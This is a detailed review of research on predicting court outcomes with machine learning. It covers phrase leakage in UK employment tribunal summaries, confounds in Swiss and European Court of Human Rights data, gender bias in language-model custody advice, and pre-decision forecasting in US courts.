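**Training on the listed phrases alone** shows whether they are enough to predict the outcome. With only these phrases, the model regained most of its original score and scored higher than the students. This does not prove that the original model used them, because its input included 4,800 other phrases. Nor does it prove that the phrases are leakage, since phrases that a claimant could have written before the hearing may also predict the outcome.

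Both kinds may be on the list. Suppose a program got every leaky claim right and predicted "loss" for the rest. If the leaky claims had the same mix of outcomes as the whole dataset, its macro-F1 would be about 0.51. The model with 200 phrases scored 0.561, so it probably also used predictive information in claims that neither student had marked as leaky. That information could be leakage the students missed, or it could have been available before the decision. But the leaky claims may well have a different mix of outcomes, which would change the 0.51 estimate.

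**Removing the phrases at test time** shows whether the trained model depends on them. Its score fell by 1.4 points, so it used them, but not heavily. Removing any 200 phrases might lower the score a little, and the experiments do not include a control with 200 randomly chosen phrases of similar frequency. The difference is also small for a test of this size. If the score were accuracy, 1.4 points would be about 16 of the 1,128 claims, some of which may come from the same cases.

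Removing the phrases before training tests whether a model can predict outcomes without them. The retrained model scored 0.616, less than a point below the original. Watson and colleagues conclude that models use shortcuts when they are available but can still extract "genuine legal signals" when they are not. In the conference slides *AI-based Court Outcome Prediction*, Steffek (2026) makes the stronger claim that "shortcut learning can be remedied". Whether the experiment supports this claim depends on how good the list of removed phrases is.

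### What the list catches and misses

One of the phrases that counted most towards a win was "unauthorised deduction from". The next word is usually "wages", which completes the name of a type of claim. A worker could write this on the ET1 claim form before the tribunal had decided anything, so if such claims tend to succeed, a forecasting program could properly use the phrase. But a tribunal might also write it when upholding a claim, and the three words alone don't show which use it is.

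"Claimant failed to", which counted towards a loss, has a similar problem. The phrase reveals the tribunal's conclusion when followed by "establish discrimination", but describes something the parties knew before the judgment when followed by "attend the hearing". "Respondents failed to" is also on the list, although many claimants make allegations such as "the respondents failed to pay me".

A law professor and a law PhD candidate independently checked 30 phrases, ten from each of DeepSeek's three categories (explicit leakage, implicit leakage and no leakage). They agreed with each other on whether a phrase leaked at all for 73 percent of the phrases. DeepSeek's labels matched the PhD candidate's for 67 percent and the professor's for 53 percent. Labelling every phrase as leakage would also have matched DeepSeek 67 percent of the time, because DeepSeek had marked 20 of the 30 as leakage.

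The professor disagreed with DeepSeek on 14 phrases. DeepSeek had labelled only ten of the sampled phrases "no leakage", so the professor must have rejected at least four of the 20 it had labelled as leakage. The sample is too small to estimate how much leakage the list misses. Even if both reviewers had found all ten "no leakage" phrases harmless, as many as a quarter of the 4,800 unlisted phrases could be leaky. If only one in ten were, the list would be missing 480 leaky phrases, more than twice as many as it contains.

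Watson and colleagues reply that their experiments need a list that covers many of the strongest cues, even if it is imperfect. This is a fair answer to the objection that the list includes harmless phrases, at least in the removal experiments, because removing those phrases only makes the task harder. But the same phrases may inflate the score of the model trained on the list alone. Leaky phrases that are missing from the list also weaken the claim that the retrained model has learned from legitimate information.

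### Whether useful signal survives

The 200 phrases alone were enough for a score of 0.561, yet removing them before training lowered performance by less than a point, probably because much of their information also appears elsewhere in the summaries. This difficulty is well known in research on explaining neural networks. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a test in which researchers remove supposedly important inputs and retrain the model. If accuracy does not fall, the inputs may have been unimportant, or another input may contain the same information.

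Take an invented summary of a dismissal case:

> The claimant failed to show that her manager had ignored her complaint. The employer carried out a reasonable investigation and had an honest belief in her misconduct.

Deleting "claimant failed to" removes only one clue to the outcome. The second sentence still contains the tribunal's findings on two questions that often decide whether a dismissal was fair. A retrained model can give more weight to "a reasonable investigation" and still predict a loss from the tribunal's conclusions, so its score would hardly change.

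Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, dealt with such redundancy by masking in rounds. They masked the words that a model relied on most, retrained it, then found and masked the words it now relied on. They compared the model's score after each round with its score when the same number of random words were masked. They were checking explanations of models, but the procedure could be adapted to measure leakage if lawyers reviewed the most heavily weighted phrases after each round and removed only those that disclosed a finding. The scores would still need careful interpretation because they partly reflect the structure of the data, as *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns.

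Some legitimate signal almost certainly survives. The type of claim and the worker's length of service are known before the hearing, and it would be surprising if they were useless for prediction. Testing a model that received only the type of claim would give a rough idea of how much such information helps. The masking experiment shows that this model can do nearly as well without these 200 phrases, which is a narrower finding than the conclusion drawn from it. It does not show how much of the 0.616 would remain for someone who had only the information available before the judgment.

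The result may also not carry over to more capable models. In *Towards Explainable Adjudicative Variance*, Sójka, Steffek and Grabmair (2026) predicted whole-case outcomes from similar summaries and the judge's identity. They reached a macro-F1 of 0.53 with a small language model and 0.65 with Google's much larger Gemma 4. The larger model may have been better at analysing the legal dispute, or at detecting hints that no list of three-word phrases would catch. Sójka and colleagues acknowledge that some of the performance may come from such hints. They argue that including the judge's identity helps separate a judge's writing style from the facts, but their experiments do not test this, because they swapped the judges and left the text unchanged.

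### Using the claim and response forms

A more decisive test would use the ET1 and ET3 forms, which the parties write before the tribunal decides. Researchers cannot simply download these forms because, as the law firm Lewis Silkin explains in *Privacy and publicity*, there is a public register of tribunal judgments but not of claims. Outsiders can sometimes obtain the forms for a particular case. In *Guardian News and Media Ltd v Rozanov* (2022), as summarised by Employment Cases Update, a *Guardian* reporter asked for documents after the judgment, and the tribunal ordered the release of both forms but refused the other documents. Collecting thousands of cases for a training set this way would be slow, but a test set needs only a few hundred.

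Researchers could then predict the same claims from the judgment summary, the masked summary and a summary of the two forms. If the masked summaries gave much better predictions than the forms, some leakage might remain, or the forms might lack evidence that the parties produced later. Watson and colleagues raise this problem about the Strasbourg comparison. Adding witness statements and other evidence filed before the hearing would help separate the two explanations. Lawyers could also check which facts in the judgment summary were missing from all the earlier documents, and whether those facts accounted for the better predictions.

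The safest version would follow Medvedeva and McBride's advice to use pending cases and wait for the results. A language model could not have memorised those judgments in advance. The study would also include claimants who settle before a hearing, whose disputes usually produce no judgment.

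## Country, region and other confounds in Swiss and European cases

Even without any phrases that reveal the outcome, a facts section still shows which country the applicant sued, which lower court decided first and often whether the applicant is a man or a woman. Any of these details may be a confound. The Swiss benchmark is useful for finding confounds because its developers recorded each case's language, canton, area of law and year.

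### Swiss scores by language, area of law and canton

Niklaus and colleagues trained their models on judgments from 2000 to 2014, tuned them on 2015 and 2016, and tested them on 2017 to 2020. They excluded appeals that the court had rejected as inadmissible or closed as no longer needed, because the facts section does not give the formal reasons for those outcomes, but someone about to appeal cannot rule them out. The table gives macro-F1 scores in percent.

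| Model | German | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "dismissal" | 44.5 | 44.9 | 44.8 |
| Linear model | 52.6 | 56.6 | 53.9 |
| BERT, first 512 tokens | 63.7 | 58.6 | 55.2 |
| Hierarchical BERT, 2021 | 68.5 | 70.2 | 57.1 |
| Hierarchical BERT, 2022 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 68.2 |

None of the 2021 models was right more often than the rule of always answering "dismissal". They beat it only on macro-F1.

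The last row suggests that the low Italian score was not due to having only about 3,000 Italian training cases, compared with 35,000 in German. In *An Empirical Study on Cross-X Transfer for Legal Judgment Prediction*, Niklaus, Stürmer and Chalkidis (2022) used the same Italian cases and gained 11 points. They attribute the gain to a small correction to how the program fills unused space in short documents, though they also changed how it combines the chunks of a text. Adding machine translations of the German and French cases raised the Italian score to 71.9, level with the other languages.

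The differences between areas of law are larger and have persisted. On German-language cases, the 2021 model scored 83 percent in criminal law, 69 in social law, 66 in civil law and 54 in public law, where random guessing would score about 50. Legal experts told Niklaus and colleagues that Swiss criminal case law is more uniform than the rest. They also suggest that the extra time clerks spend on the facts in criminal cases makes those sections more informative, though it could mean that more of the outcome leaks into them.

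Scores also varied between cantons in the French-language cases, but the differences were unrelated to how many cases a canton had or how often its appeals succeeded. Some of the variation may be chance. The 2022 experiments give some reason to think that the models did not depend heavily on local habits. A model that Niklaus and colleagues trained only on cases from north-western Switzerland scored 66.0 on Zürich cases, slightly higher than the 65.5 scored by a model trained on cases from Zürich. It also scored higher on eastern Swiss cases than a model trained on cases from that region.

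### Hiding sentences and swapping courts

In *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction*, Santosh, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024) investigated which sentences the Swiss models used. Three legal experts read 108 judgments in full and marked the parts of the facts that supported or opposed the outcome. The researchers then deleted one to four sentences at a time and recorded how the model's confidence in its prediction changed. They counted the deleted text as supporting if confidence fell and as opposing if it rose.

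For supporting passages, the models' F1 against the experts' markings was 15 to 27 percent in German, 40 to 49 in French and 11 to 20 in Italian. The paper gives no baseline for these scores, but its counts allow a rough one. In French, 2,467 of the 6,406 deletions removed supporting text. A model whose confidence rose or fell at random would pick out half of these, with a precision of 39 percent, so its F1 would be

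2 × 0.39 × 0.50 / (0.39 + 0.50) ≈ 0.44

The French models, which seem to do best, are therefore close to chance. The same calculation gives a chance score of 16 percent for German and 4 percent for Italian, so the Italian models did much better than chance despite their scores being the lowest. The experts also had an advantage, because they had read the court's reasoning before marking the facts.

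More accurate models did not always agree more closely with the experts. Adding translated cases to a model trained on all three languages raised its German macro-F1 from 68.7 to 70.6, but its score for supporting passages fell from 27 to 22.

Santosh and colleagues also replaced the lower court's name with another court's, without changing the rest of the text. The name takes up about seven words out of 350. Swapping it usually moved the model's confidence by a few points, and in the worst case about 5 percent of predictions flipped from approval to dismissal. Predictions for Italian-language cases depended more on the court's name when the model had trained on all three languages, although that training also made them more accurate. Some of the gain in accuracy may have come from learning which courts the Federal Supreme Court tends to overrule.

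This test is cleaner than comparing cantons because only the court's name changes. But the name is not leakage, since an appellant knows which court decided the case, and a lawyer might well want a forecast to take it into account.

### Signs of inadmissible cases in the Strasbourg data

In *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English*, Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras (2019) tested whether programs that predict judgments rely on names, using about 11,500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They trained the programs on the facts sections of cases up to 2013 and tested them on cases from 2014 to 2018. A hierarchical BERT reached a macro-F1 of 82.0, compared with 71.8 for a support vector machine. They then replaced the names of people, places and organisations with labels, so that "Kharkiv" became "LOCATION", and trained the programs again. Hierarchical BERT's score fell to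 80.1, which they took as a sign of bias, while the scores of three other programs fell by less than a point each.

The programs may have used the country even if the loss was small, because name-finding software misses some names and the kind of complaint can also suggest which state is involved.

In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) found a bigger problem with the dataset. Of its 3,549 "no violation" training cases, 2,608 were inadmissible applications, and the Court lays out those decisions differently from full judgments. The facts sections of these decisions nearly all open with a stock sentence on the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer. Full judgments put that sentence in the procedure section, which the dataset leaves out, so the word "represented" appeared in 68 percent of the non-violation cases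 and only 17 percent of the violation cases. Paragraph numbers also distinguished the two kinds of document, because the facts of a full judgment start several paragraphs in.

When Santosh and colleagues deleted the paragraph numbers from the test cases, the macro-F1 of a similar model fell from 81 to 51, about chance level. Adding "represented" to the facts of a violation case could flip the prediction. Yet a model trained without paragraph numbers scored 83, presumably because the stock sentence and other signs remained. The 2019 scores therefore depended a good deal on telling two kinds of document apart. The Groningen group's 2021 experiment also mixed inadmissible applications with judgments, which makes it more likely that its high scores on final facts had the same cause.

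### Training a model to ignore distractors

To find such distractors without guessing them in advance, Santosh and colleagues trained very small decision trees to predict outcomes from single words, removed the words that the trees used, and repeated this several times. A lawyer who specialises in the Strasbourg court then picked out the removed words that had no legal relevance. For the violation task, these included "represented", "national", "practising" and "lawyer". The team also counted the respondent state (the country sued) and the length of the facts as distractors.

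To suppress them, they used adversarial training. One part of the model, the encoder, turns the text into a list of numbers, and another part predicts the outcome from that list. A third part tries to name the country from the same list. Training improves this third part as usual, but adjusts the encoder to minimise

outcome loss − λ × country loss

where a loss measures how wrong a prediction is and λ sets how strongly the country counts. The encoder thus does best when its numbers help to predict the outcome and are useless for naming the country. Length and the listed words had adversaries of their own.

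The table covers two tasks, predicting whether the Court found any violation and predicting which articles it found violated. Agreement is the share of the model's most influential paragraphs that a lawyer had also marked. If the lawyer marked six paragraphs, for example, the comparison uses the model's top six.

| Version | Any violation: macro-F1 | Any violation: agreement | Which articles: macro-F1 | Which articles: agreement |
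|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs chosen at random | – | 28.2% | – | 36.7% |
| Original model | 81.2 | 29.7% | 58.8 | 40.1% |
| Paragraph numbers removed | 82.7 | 31.5% | 58.4 | 41.9% |
| Country also suppressed | 81.2 | 33.4% | 56.4 | 43.6% |
| Country, length and words suppressed | 81.5 | 34.5% | 58.1 | 46.0% |

The original model for "any violation" had a macro-F1 of 81, but the paragraphs it chose matched the lawyer's hardly better than chance. Suppressing all the distractors improved agreement with almost no loss of accuracy, though fewer than half of the chosen paragraphs matched the lawyer's. The samples were small, at most 50 cases, and each agreement score has a standard error of about 3 points. The gains are more convincing when the versions are compared case by case, where comparing the last row with the third gives p-values of 0.013 and 0.008.

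The same lawyer picked the distracting words and marked the paragraphs for the first task, which one might object to, but the gain was larger on the second task, where the markings came from an earlier study. The word lists are easier to criticise. For the articles task, the lawyer classed "detained" and "investigation" as irrelevant, on the view that a relevant word must be usable in legal reasoning by itself. But Article 5 is about detention, so a model prevented from using the word "detained" may lose useful information.

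The earlier study, *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2021), used a model that had to select about 30 percent of the paragraphs and base its prediction on those alone. The model predicted which articles the applicant had invoked, which is easier than predicting the ruling. On the 50 cases that a lawyer had marked, agreement between the model's selection and the lawyer's was 54 percent, compared with 35 percent for random paragraphs. Santosh and colleagues' fully adjusted model reached 45 percent on the same task and markings. The two models differ in other ways, but building the selection into the model seems to work better than working out afterwards which paragraphs it relied on.

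The 2021 model still made mistakes that a lawyer would notice, such as treating mentions of health problems and medical examinations as signs of an Article 3 complaint even without concrete evidence of ill-treatment. Chalkidis and colleagues found no demographic bias when they read through the model's selections, but they add that such bias could be hidden in its internal representation of the text.

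### Whether a country's record should count

Santosh and colleagues treat the respondent state as a distractor because a judge will not decide a case based on which government it is against. This is hard to dispute as a standard for judges. A judge who relied on the country's record would be deciding one person's complaint by the results of other people's, and would carry past patterns into new decisions.

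A country's record is useful to an applicant deciding whether to complain. If prisoners in one country had won nine of their last ten complaints about overcrowding, that would be good evidence about the eleventh, and a lawyer who didn't mention it would be giving poor advice. The record can also indicate a legally relevant fact that the text mentions only briefly, such as a lasting problem in the country's prisons. Santosh and colleagues accept that some fact patterns are specific to certain states.

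Lawyers and judges may use the same program, and a user who sees "80 percent violation" can't tell how much of that figure comes from the facts of the case.

The experiments suggest that a court would lose little predictive performance by suppressing the country. Doing so lowered macro-F1 by 0.3 to 2 points across four tasks, compared with removing only the paragraph numbers. Adversarial training may leave traces of the country behind, so the country's true contribution could be somewhat larger. Results from Steging and colleagues also hint that the country adds little. They trained four kinds of program on different parts of Strasbourg judgments, and the procedure section, which often reveals the country but contains little about the complaint, was the weakest input overall.

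For lawyers' tools, disclosing the effect of confounds seems better than suppressing it. Santosh and colleagues recommend comparing every model with simple baselines that exploit the known distractors. One baseline could use each country's past results, and another the article invoked, since in their training data the Court found a violation in 85 percent of the cases that alleged a breach of Article 6, but in only 31 percent of those under Article 14, on discrimination. A developer could then show how much the text of the case adds. The choice of score also matters. Steging and colleagues point out that always answering "violation" gets an F1 of 90 percent for violations on their data. They prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero for that rule.

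### Groups with less reliable predictions

A model can also be less accurate for some groups than for others without favouring either side. *FairLex* (Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues, 2022) defines a fair model as one that performs about equally well for every group. On Strasbourg cases, its model had a macro-F1 of 70 for complaints against central and eastern European states and 49 for those against the rest. Another table in the paper implies a smaller but still large gap of 17 points.

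One obvious explanation is that the eastern states supplied 80 percent of the training cases. Another is that the outcome the model predicted worst made up 57 percent of the test cases in the smaller group, compared with 7 percent in the larger one. A shortage of training cases cannot explain the results for gender. The model scored 61 for women and 54 for men, although women brought only 23 percent of the training cases in which the applicant's gender was known.

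Those gender labels are uncertain because the researchers inferred them from pronouns and similar words. Many labels were also missing, so *HALF* (2025), which reuses the Strasbourg cases to test newer language models, used another model, o4-mini, to fill them in.

Chalkidis and colleagues tried several training methods meant to close such gaps, but none helped consistently. Group DRO, for example, gives more weight to whichever group the model is currently predicting worst. With it, the lowest score among the Swiss languages rose from 65 to 70, but the lowest among areas of law fell from 57 to 53.

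### Mothers and fathers in a Czech custody case

People without a lawyer may ask a chatbot about their dispute. Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLMs*, gave four language models an invented Czech divorce case and asked how the parents should share the care of their children. In each version, one parent had a problem, such as depression, heavy drinking or violence towards the children. The parents were named either "Adam" and "Eve" or "Parent1" and "Parent2". The researchers repeated every combination 20 times and got 2,494 usable answers.

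Eve had taken parental leave and earned less than Adam, so comparing them directly would mix the effect of gender with that of circumstances. Parent2 had the same circumstances as Eve. Subtracting the gap between the neutral parents from the gap between Adam and Eve gives a better estimate of the effect of the names alone. The table shows the average percentage of care that went to the parent with the problem.

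| Model | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 | Effect of the names, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3 | 48.9 | 31.7 | 34.5 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5 nano | 31.4 | 35.4 | 32.8 | 31.8 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.5 | 33.0 | 27.3 | 30.2 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | 37.7 | 40.7 | 38.5 | 41.6 | −0.1 |

Three models favoured the mother, but Llama did not. The method may understate the effect because a model could infer from the parental leave that Parent2 was the mother.

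Claude's figure needs more caution. When one parent had been violent towards the other, Claude appears to have given the violent parent 68 percent of the care if it was Eve and 27 percent if it was Adam. When one parent had moved the children away without consent, the figures were 70 and 29. Each pair adds up to nearly 100, as would happen if Claude had recommended about 30 percent for the offending parent in either case and the script had recorded the other parent's share when that parent was Eve. The published averages are not enough to tell whether this happened, and Harašta and colleagues kept few of the full answers. They call their results preliminary and report no significance tests.

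The dispute about a country's record also arises here. Czech custody law is neutral between mothers and fathers, but in 2024 the courts gave mothers sole custody in 64.5 percent of cases. If courts treat otherwise similar parents differently, a forecast might properly lean towards the mother, though these totals cannot show whether they do. However, the researchers had told the models to apply Czech law, so a parent's name should make no difference.

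### Change over time

In 2012, mothers received sole custody in 86.6 percent of Czech cases. A model trained on those older cases would overstate a mother's chances of sole custody today, even if its predictions were accurate at the time.

Predictions seem to go out of date faster for some courts than for others. In Strasbourg, the Groningen group's scores fell by 8 to 10 points when it trained only on earlier judgments. The Swiss models scored about 70 on the validation years 2015 and 2016 and 68.5 on the test years 2017 to 2020. Niklaus and colleagues saw no notable change from one test year to the next, but they caution that four years is a short period.

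One possible reason for the difference is that the mix of outcomes changed more between the training and test years in the Strasbourg cases than in the Swiss ones. *FairLex* measures this shift on a scale where 0 means no change, and reports 0.17 to 0.32 for the various groups of Strasbourg cases and at most 0.08 for the Swiss ones. The comparison is rough, because the Strasbourg task has eleven possible labels and the Swiss task only two. Within each court, the groups with the largest shifts were not generally the ones that the model predicted worst, so the shift does not explain the gaps between groups.

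## United States courts: forecasts made before the decision

Most of the programs described so far read text that a court wrote after deciding the case. Several American studies use only information available before the decision, such as the kind of dispute, the lower court's ruling or the parties' filings. Their accuracy is mostly between 60 and 75 percent.

### The 2002 Term contest

The US Supreme Court mainly hears appeals, and either affirms the lower court's ruling or reverses it. For the term that began in October 2002, the political scientists Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn and the law professors Theodore Ruger and Pauline Kim set up a contest between a statistical model and legal experts. Both had to forecast the outcome of each case before oral argument, when the justices question the lawyers. *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues,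 2004) describes the results.

The model used six facts about each case:

- the federal circuit (the region) it came from
- the area of law, such as civil rights
- the type of petitioner, the party asking the Court to change the ruling
- the type of respondent, the party on the other side
- whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative
- whether the petitioner argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional

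The researchers trained the model on all 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided together. It used classification trees, which work like flow charts in which each answer leads to another question or to a forecast. Two trees first checked whether the Court was likely to be unanimous. If not, nine more trees each forecast one justice's vote, and the majority of those votes became the forecast for the case.

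The tree for Justice Sandra Day O'Connor began with the lower court's ruling. If that ruling was liberal, the tree forecast that she would vote to reverse, without using any other input. It therefore gave the same forecast for two University of Michigan cases on race in admissions. The forecast was wrong in *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), where the law school assessed each applicant individually, and right in *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), where the undergraduate college gave minority applicants automatic points. None of the six inputs could capture this difference between the admissions policies.

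Of the 83 experts, 71 were academics and 12 were appellate lawyers, and 38 of the 83 had clerked for a Supreme Court justice. They received the lower court's opinion and references to the parties' briefs, and could use anything else they liked. Most cases had two or three experts, who did not discuss their forecasts with one another.

| Forecast | Model | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the case | 51 of 68 (75.0%) | 101 of 171 (59.1%) |
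| Votes of individual justices | 400 of 600 (66.7%) | 1,015 of 1,494 (67.9%) |

The experts were slightly better at forecasting votes but much worse at forecasting results. They did best with the most liberal and most conservative justices and worst with O'Connor, whose vote could often decide a close case.

The experts' 59 percent accuracy is probably lower than always predicting "reverse" would have achieved. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) reports that the Court reversed in 63 percent of cases over 35 recent terms. If the 2002 Term was similar, this rule would have been right in about 43 of the 68 cases. The model was right in 51, but with so few cases its margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so even its lead over the rule is uncertain.

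Its lead over the experts also depends on how one counts the experts' forecasts. In the 61 cases where a majority of the experts agreed, that majority was right 66 percent of the time, 9 points below the model's 75 percent. With so few cases, that gap could easily be chance. The 75 percent is a corrected score. A programming error made the forecasts first posted on the project's website differ from those of the model's trees, and the researchers replaced them.

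Martin and colleagues call the model "essentially nonlegal" because it had no access to precedents, statutes or the Court's reasons. They conclude that in many cases an expert's skill in legal analysis does not help much with prediction. But the experts did not rely on law alone. In 67.5 percent of the survey responses, they rated the justices' policy preferences on the issue as important to their forecast, which limits how far the result supports legal realism.

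The experts did much better than the model in eight cases about judicial power, which mostly involved technical questions of procedure. *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete* (2003), for example, was about whether an employer could move a worker's lawsuit from state to federal court. All three experts correctly forecast that the Court would affirm unanimously, while the model forecast a 5–4 reversal. Legal texts and precedents probably matter more in such cases, where the justices have less of a political stake. Eight cases are a small sample, but the pattern is a reason not to treat the model's overall success as proof that law is unimportant at the Court.

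### Two centuries of coded cases

The 2002 model worked only while the same nine justices sat together. Katz and colleagues wanted a model that would still work when the Court's membership changed. They used the Supreme Court Database, in which experts have coded up to 240 variables for each case, and tested their model on about 28,000 decisions from 1816 to 2015.

The model is a random forest, which trains many classification trees on different random parts of the data and averages their predictions. For each term, it learned only from earlier terms. Its inputs included the issue, the parties, the lower court, the justice's identity and past rate of voting to reverse, and the ideological distance between the justice and the lower court's ruling.

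The model correctly predicted 70.2 percent of case outcomes and 71.9 percent of individual votes. It did far better over the whole period than a rule that always predicts reversal, because the Court reversed in only about 40 percent of these cases. A fairer comparison is with a rule that predicts whichever vote was more common over the previous ten terms, which was right in 67.5 percent of cases. The model beat that rule by 2.7 percentage points, or about 760 cases in two centuries. Over the past hundred years it led by nearly 5 points, which is about four cases a term at the Court's recent rate of 70 to 90 decisions.

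The model may not keep even that advantage. Katz and colleagues report that it lost ground to both rules under Chief Justice John Roberts, who took office in 2005. They suggest that the Roberts Court may be less predictable than earlier ones, though they can't tell why from their data.

Some of the inputs may also have come too late for a real forecast. One is the time between oral argument and the decision, which helps prediction because the Court tends to announce unanimous rulings quickly. Katz and colleagues reply that a user could update the number of days as they pass. But their test used the final number, so for cases with oral argument the 70 percent describes a forecast made just before the ruling. A lawyer deciding whether to settle before the hearing would not have that information. Another input is the issue in each case, which Katz and colleagues took from a database of decided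 cases, where the coding could reflect how the Court framed the dispute. The contest's organisers had coded the issue from the petitioner's brief so that it would be available early.

### Adding oral argument

The justices' questions at the hearing may hint at how they will vote. According to Medvedeva and McBride, a 2017 model by Kaufman and colleagues used oral arguments along with the database's variables and was right 74 percent of the time. That is about 4 points better than Katz and colleagues' model, but some of the difference could come from the choice of cases and methods.

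The quality of oral argument seems to matter too. A study quoted on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, found that the side with the better oral argument was more likely to win at the Court, even after allowing for the quality of the brief. A strong case is easier to argue, however, so this does not prove that good oral argument wins cases.

By the time of the hearing, the parties have paid for most of the work, so forecasts at this stage may be more useful to others. *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments* (2024) lists activists, insurers and companies that fund lawsuits among those with an interest in predicting judgments, and Katz and colleagues point out that rulings can move share prices.

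### Complaints in class actions

Lower courts have no equivalent of the Supreme Court Database, so researchers have used the text of filings, such as complaints. A plaintiff starts a lawsuit, long before any ruling, by filing a complaint that sets out the alleged wrong and asks for a remedy.

In *ClassActionPrediction*, Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues (2022) collected about 10,800 complaints from US class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of everyone harmed by the same conduct. Their best model, a version of BERT trained on American case law, predicted the outcome correctly in 66.8 percent of cases from the allegations alone. Always answering "lose" would have been correct for 51 percent of the full set of cases. Models given more of the complaint scored about 63 percent, probably because the opening pages contain a lot of generic material and the models truncated the text before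 the end.

The 66.8 percent score comes from a version of the data that treats each allegation as a separate example. If allegations from one complaint ended up in both the training and test sets, the score could be too high. Any such effect is probably small, because the best model scored 66.0 percent when the researchers joined all of a case's allegations into one text.

What the model predicts is also less clear than "win" and "lose" suggest:

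| How the case ended | Label | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement | Win | 48.6% |
| Other result for the plaintiff | Win | 0.5% |
| Dismissal that nobody opposed | Lose | 42.2% |
| Dismissal at the defendant's request | Lose | 7.0% |
| Other result for the defendant | Lose | 1.6% |

More than 90 percent of the cases ended in a settlement or an unopposed dismissal, so the model mostly predicts whether the defendant will settle rather than how a judge will rule. A settlement counts as a win for the plaintiff even if the company paid very little. Some "losses" may have been better for the plaintiff than they look, since a plaintiff can drop a suit after a private deal.

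A forecast of settlement could still be useful to a lawyer choosing which cases to take. Semo and colleagues compared their model with legal experts from their own company, Darrow AI, and with final-year law students. On 200 complaints, the model was right 63 percent of the time and the human readers 53 percent, which is not distinguishable from guessing in a sample of that size. On the complaints where the readers felt confident, they were right 60 percent of the time and the model 67 percent.

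The model's confidence also matched its accuracy more closely than the people's did. If a forecaster is 70 percent confident in each of 100 predictions, about 70 should be right. On average, the model's confidence differed from its accuracy by 5 percentage points, or 2 after a simple adjustment, while the people's differed by 17.5. A client deciding whether to pay for a lawsuit may find a realistic estimate of 55 percent more useful than a confident answer that is often wrong.

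Semo and colleagues noticed that some areas of law are strongly associated with one outcome. In a complaint about unpaid overtime, their model gave the most weight to "flsa", the abbreviation for the Fair Labor Standards Act. A user could legitimately rely on this association, but the model's predictions may reflect little more than how often each type of case settles.

*Case-level prediction of motion outcomes in civil litigation* (McConnell, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) used complaints to predict how courts would rule on motions, which are requests for a particular court order. Medvedeva and McBride report its accuracy as 61 percent but give no baseline.

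### Briefs, citations and the side that filed them

A brief contains a party's legal arguments, so it should be more useful to a program predicting the outcome than a complaint is. In *Does Lawyering Matter?*, Tippett, Alexander and colleagues (2022) studied briefs from 444 employment cases in US federal courts. In each case, one party had asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on the ground that the important facts are not in dispute. Employers filed 98 percent of these motions and won about three-quarters of them. An employee who defeats the motion can then take the case to trial.

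The researchers predicted whether each brief was on the winning side. They scored their predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Their best model used the number of citations in a brief and how often other briefs citing the same cases had won.

| Information used | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|
| Only which side filed the brief | 0.481 |
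| Four citation measures, all briefs | 0.477 |
| Two citation measures, briefs for the motion | 0.177 |
| Two citation measures, briefs against the motion | 0.189 |

The headline score of 0.48 is therefore no better than a rule that says "the side asking for summary judgment wins". Each case supplies a winning side and a losing side, and the rule labels one side of each case a winner. With this balance,

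Matthews coefficient = 2 × accuracy − 1

so a coefficient of 0.481 means that the rule is right about 74 percent of the time.

One of the four measures in Tippett and colleagues' model is the success rate of similar briefs from the same side, so the model uses some information about which side filed the brief, although they say that it matches the rule without any. Citations alone also reveal the side. A model that used only the list of cited cases predicted which side had filed a brief much better (0.450) than whether the brief would win (0.152).

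The last two rows of the table are better evidence about the value of citations, since every brief in each row comes from the same side. By the formula above, a coefficient of 0.18 would correspond to about 59 percent accuracy on evenly balanced outcomes. Even this may be too high, because the success rate for a cited case includes the results of other briefs that cite it. One of those may be the opponent's brief in the same dispute, which always has the opposite result. Unless the researchers excluded that brief, some information about the outcome could have reached the model.

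The individual citations make legal sense. The most informative was *Elrod v. Sears* (1991), which helps employers who dismissed someone because of an honest belief in misconduct. Another was *Hawkins v. PepsiCo* (2000), under which a personality conflict is a lawful reason for dismissal. The standard Supreme Court precedents were of little use for prediction because both sides cite them. Writing style had only a slight connection with winning, and sentence length had none. The words "clearly" and "obviously", which writing teachers tell lawyers to avoid, were associated with slightly better results.

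### Lawyers and access to justice

Tippett and colleagues conclude that good lawyering "may boil down to good legal research", but they accept that their data cannot separate research from the strength of the case. A lawyer can cite *Hawkins* usefully only if the dismissal followed a personality conflict. The citation may therefore reflect a good defence, a thorough lawyer, or both.

Legal research costs money, though. Large firms keep collections of old briefs and pay for legal databases, while PACER, the federal courts' system, charges ten cents a page. In the study, people without lawyers differed most from represented parties in how they used citations. *Litigation Outcome Prediction, Access to Justice, and Legal Endogeneity*, by Alexander, one of the study's researchers, cites a 2017 survey in which 71 percent of low-income American households had needed help with a civil legal problem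 in the past year. They got inadequate help or none for 86 percent of those problems.

The researchers propose a free tool that would read an opponent's brief, find the cases that other lawyers had cited successfully in reply, and supply sample briefs. The tool would be useful even if its forecasts were poor. A worker without a lawyer could use it to find *Elrod*, read the case, and explain why the employer's belief was not honest. But the tool should make clear that adding a citation with a high success rate to a brief won't necessarily raise the chance of winning.

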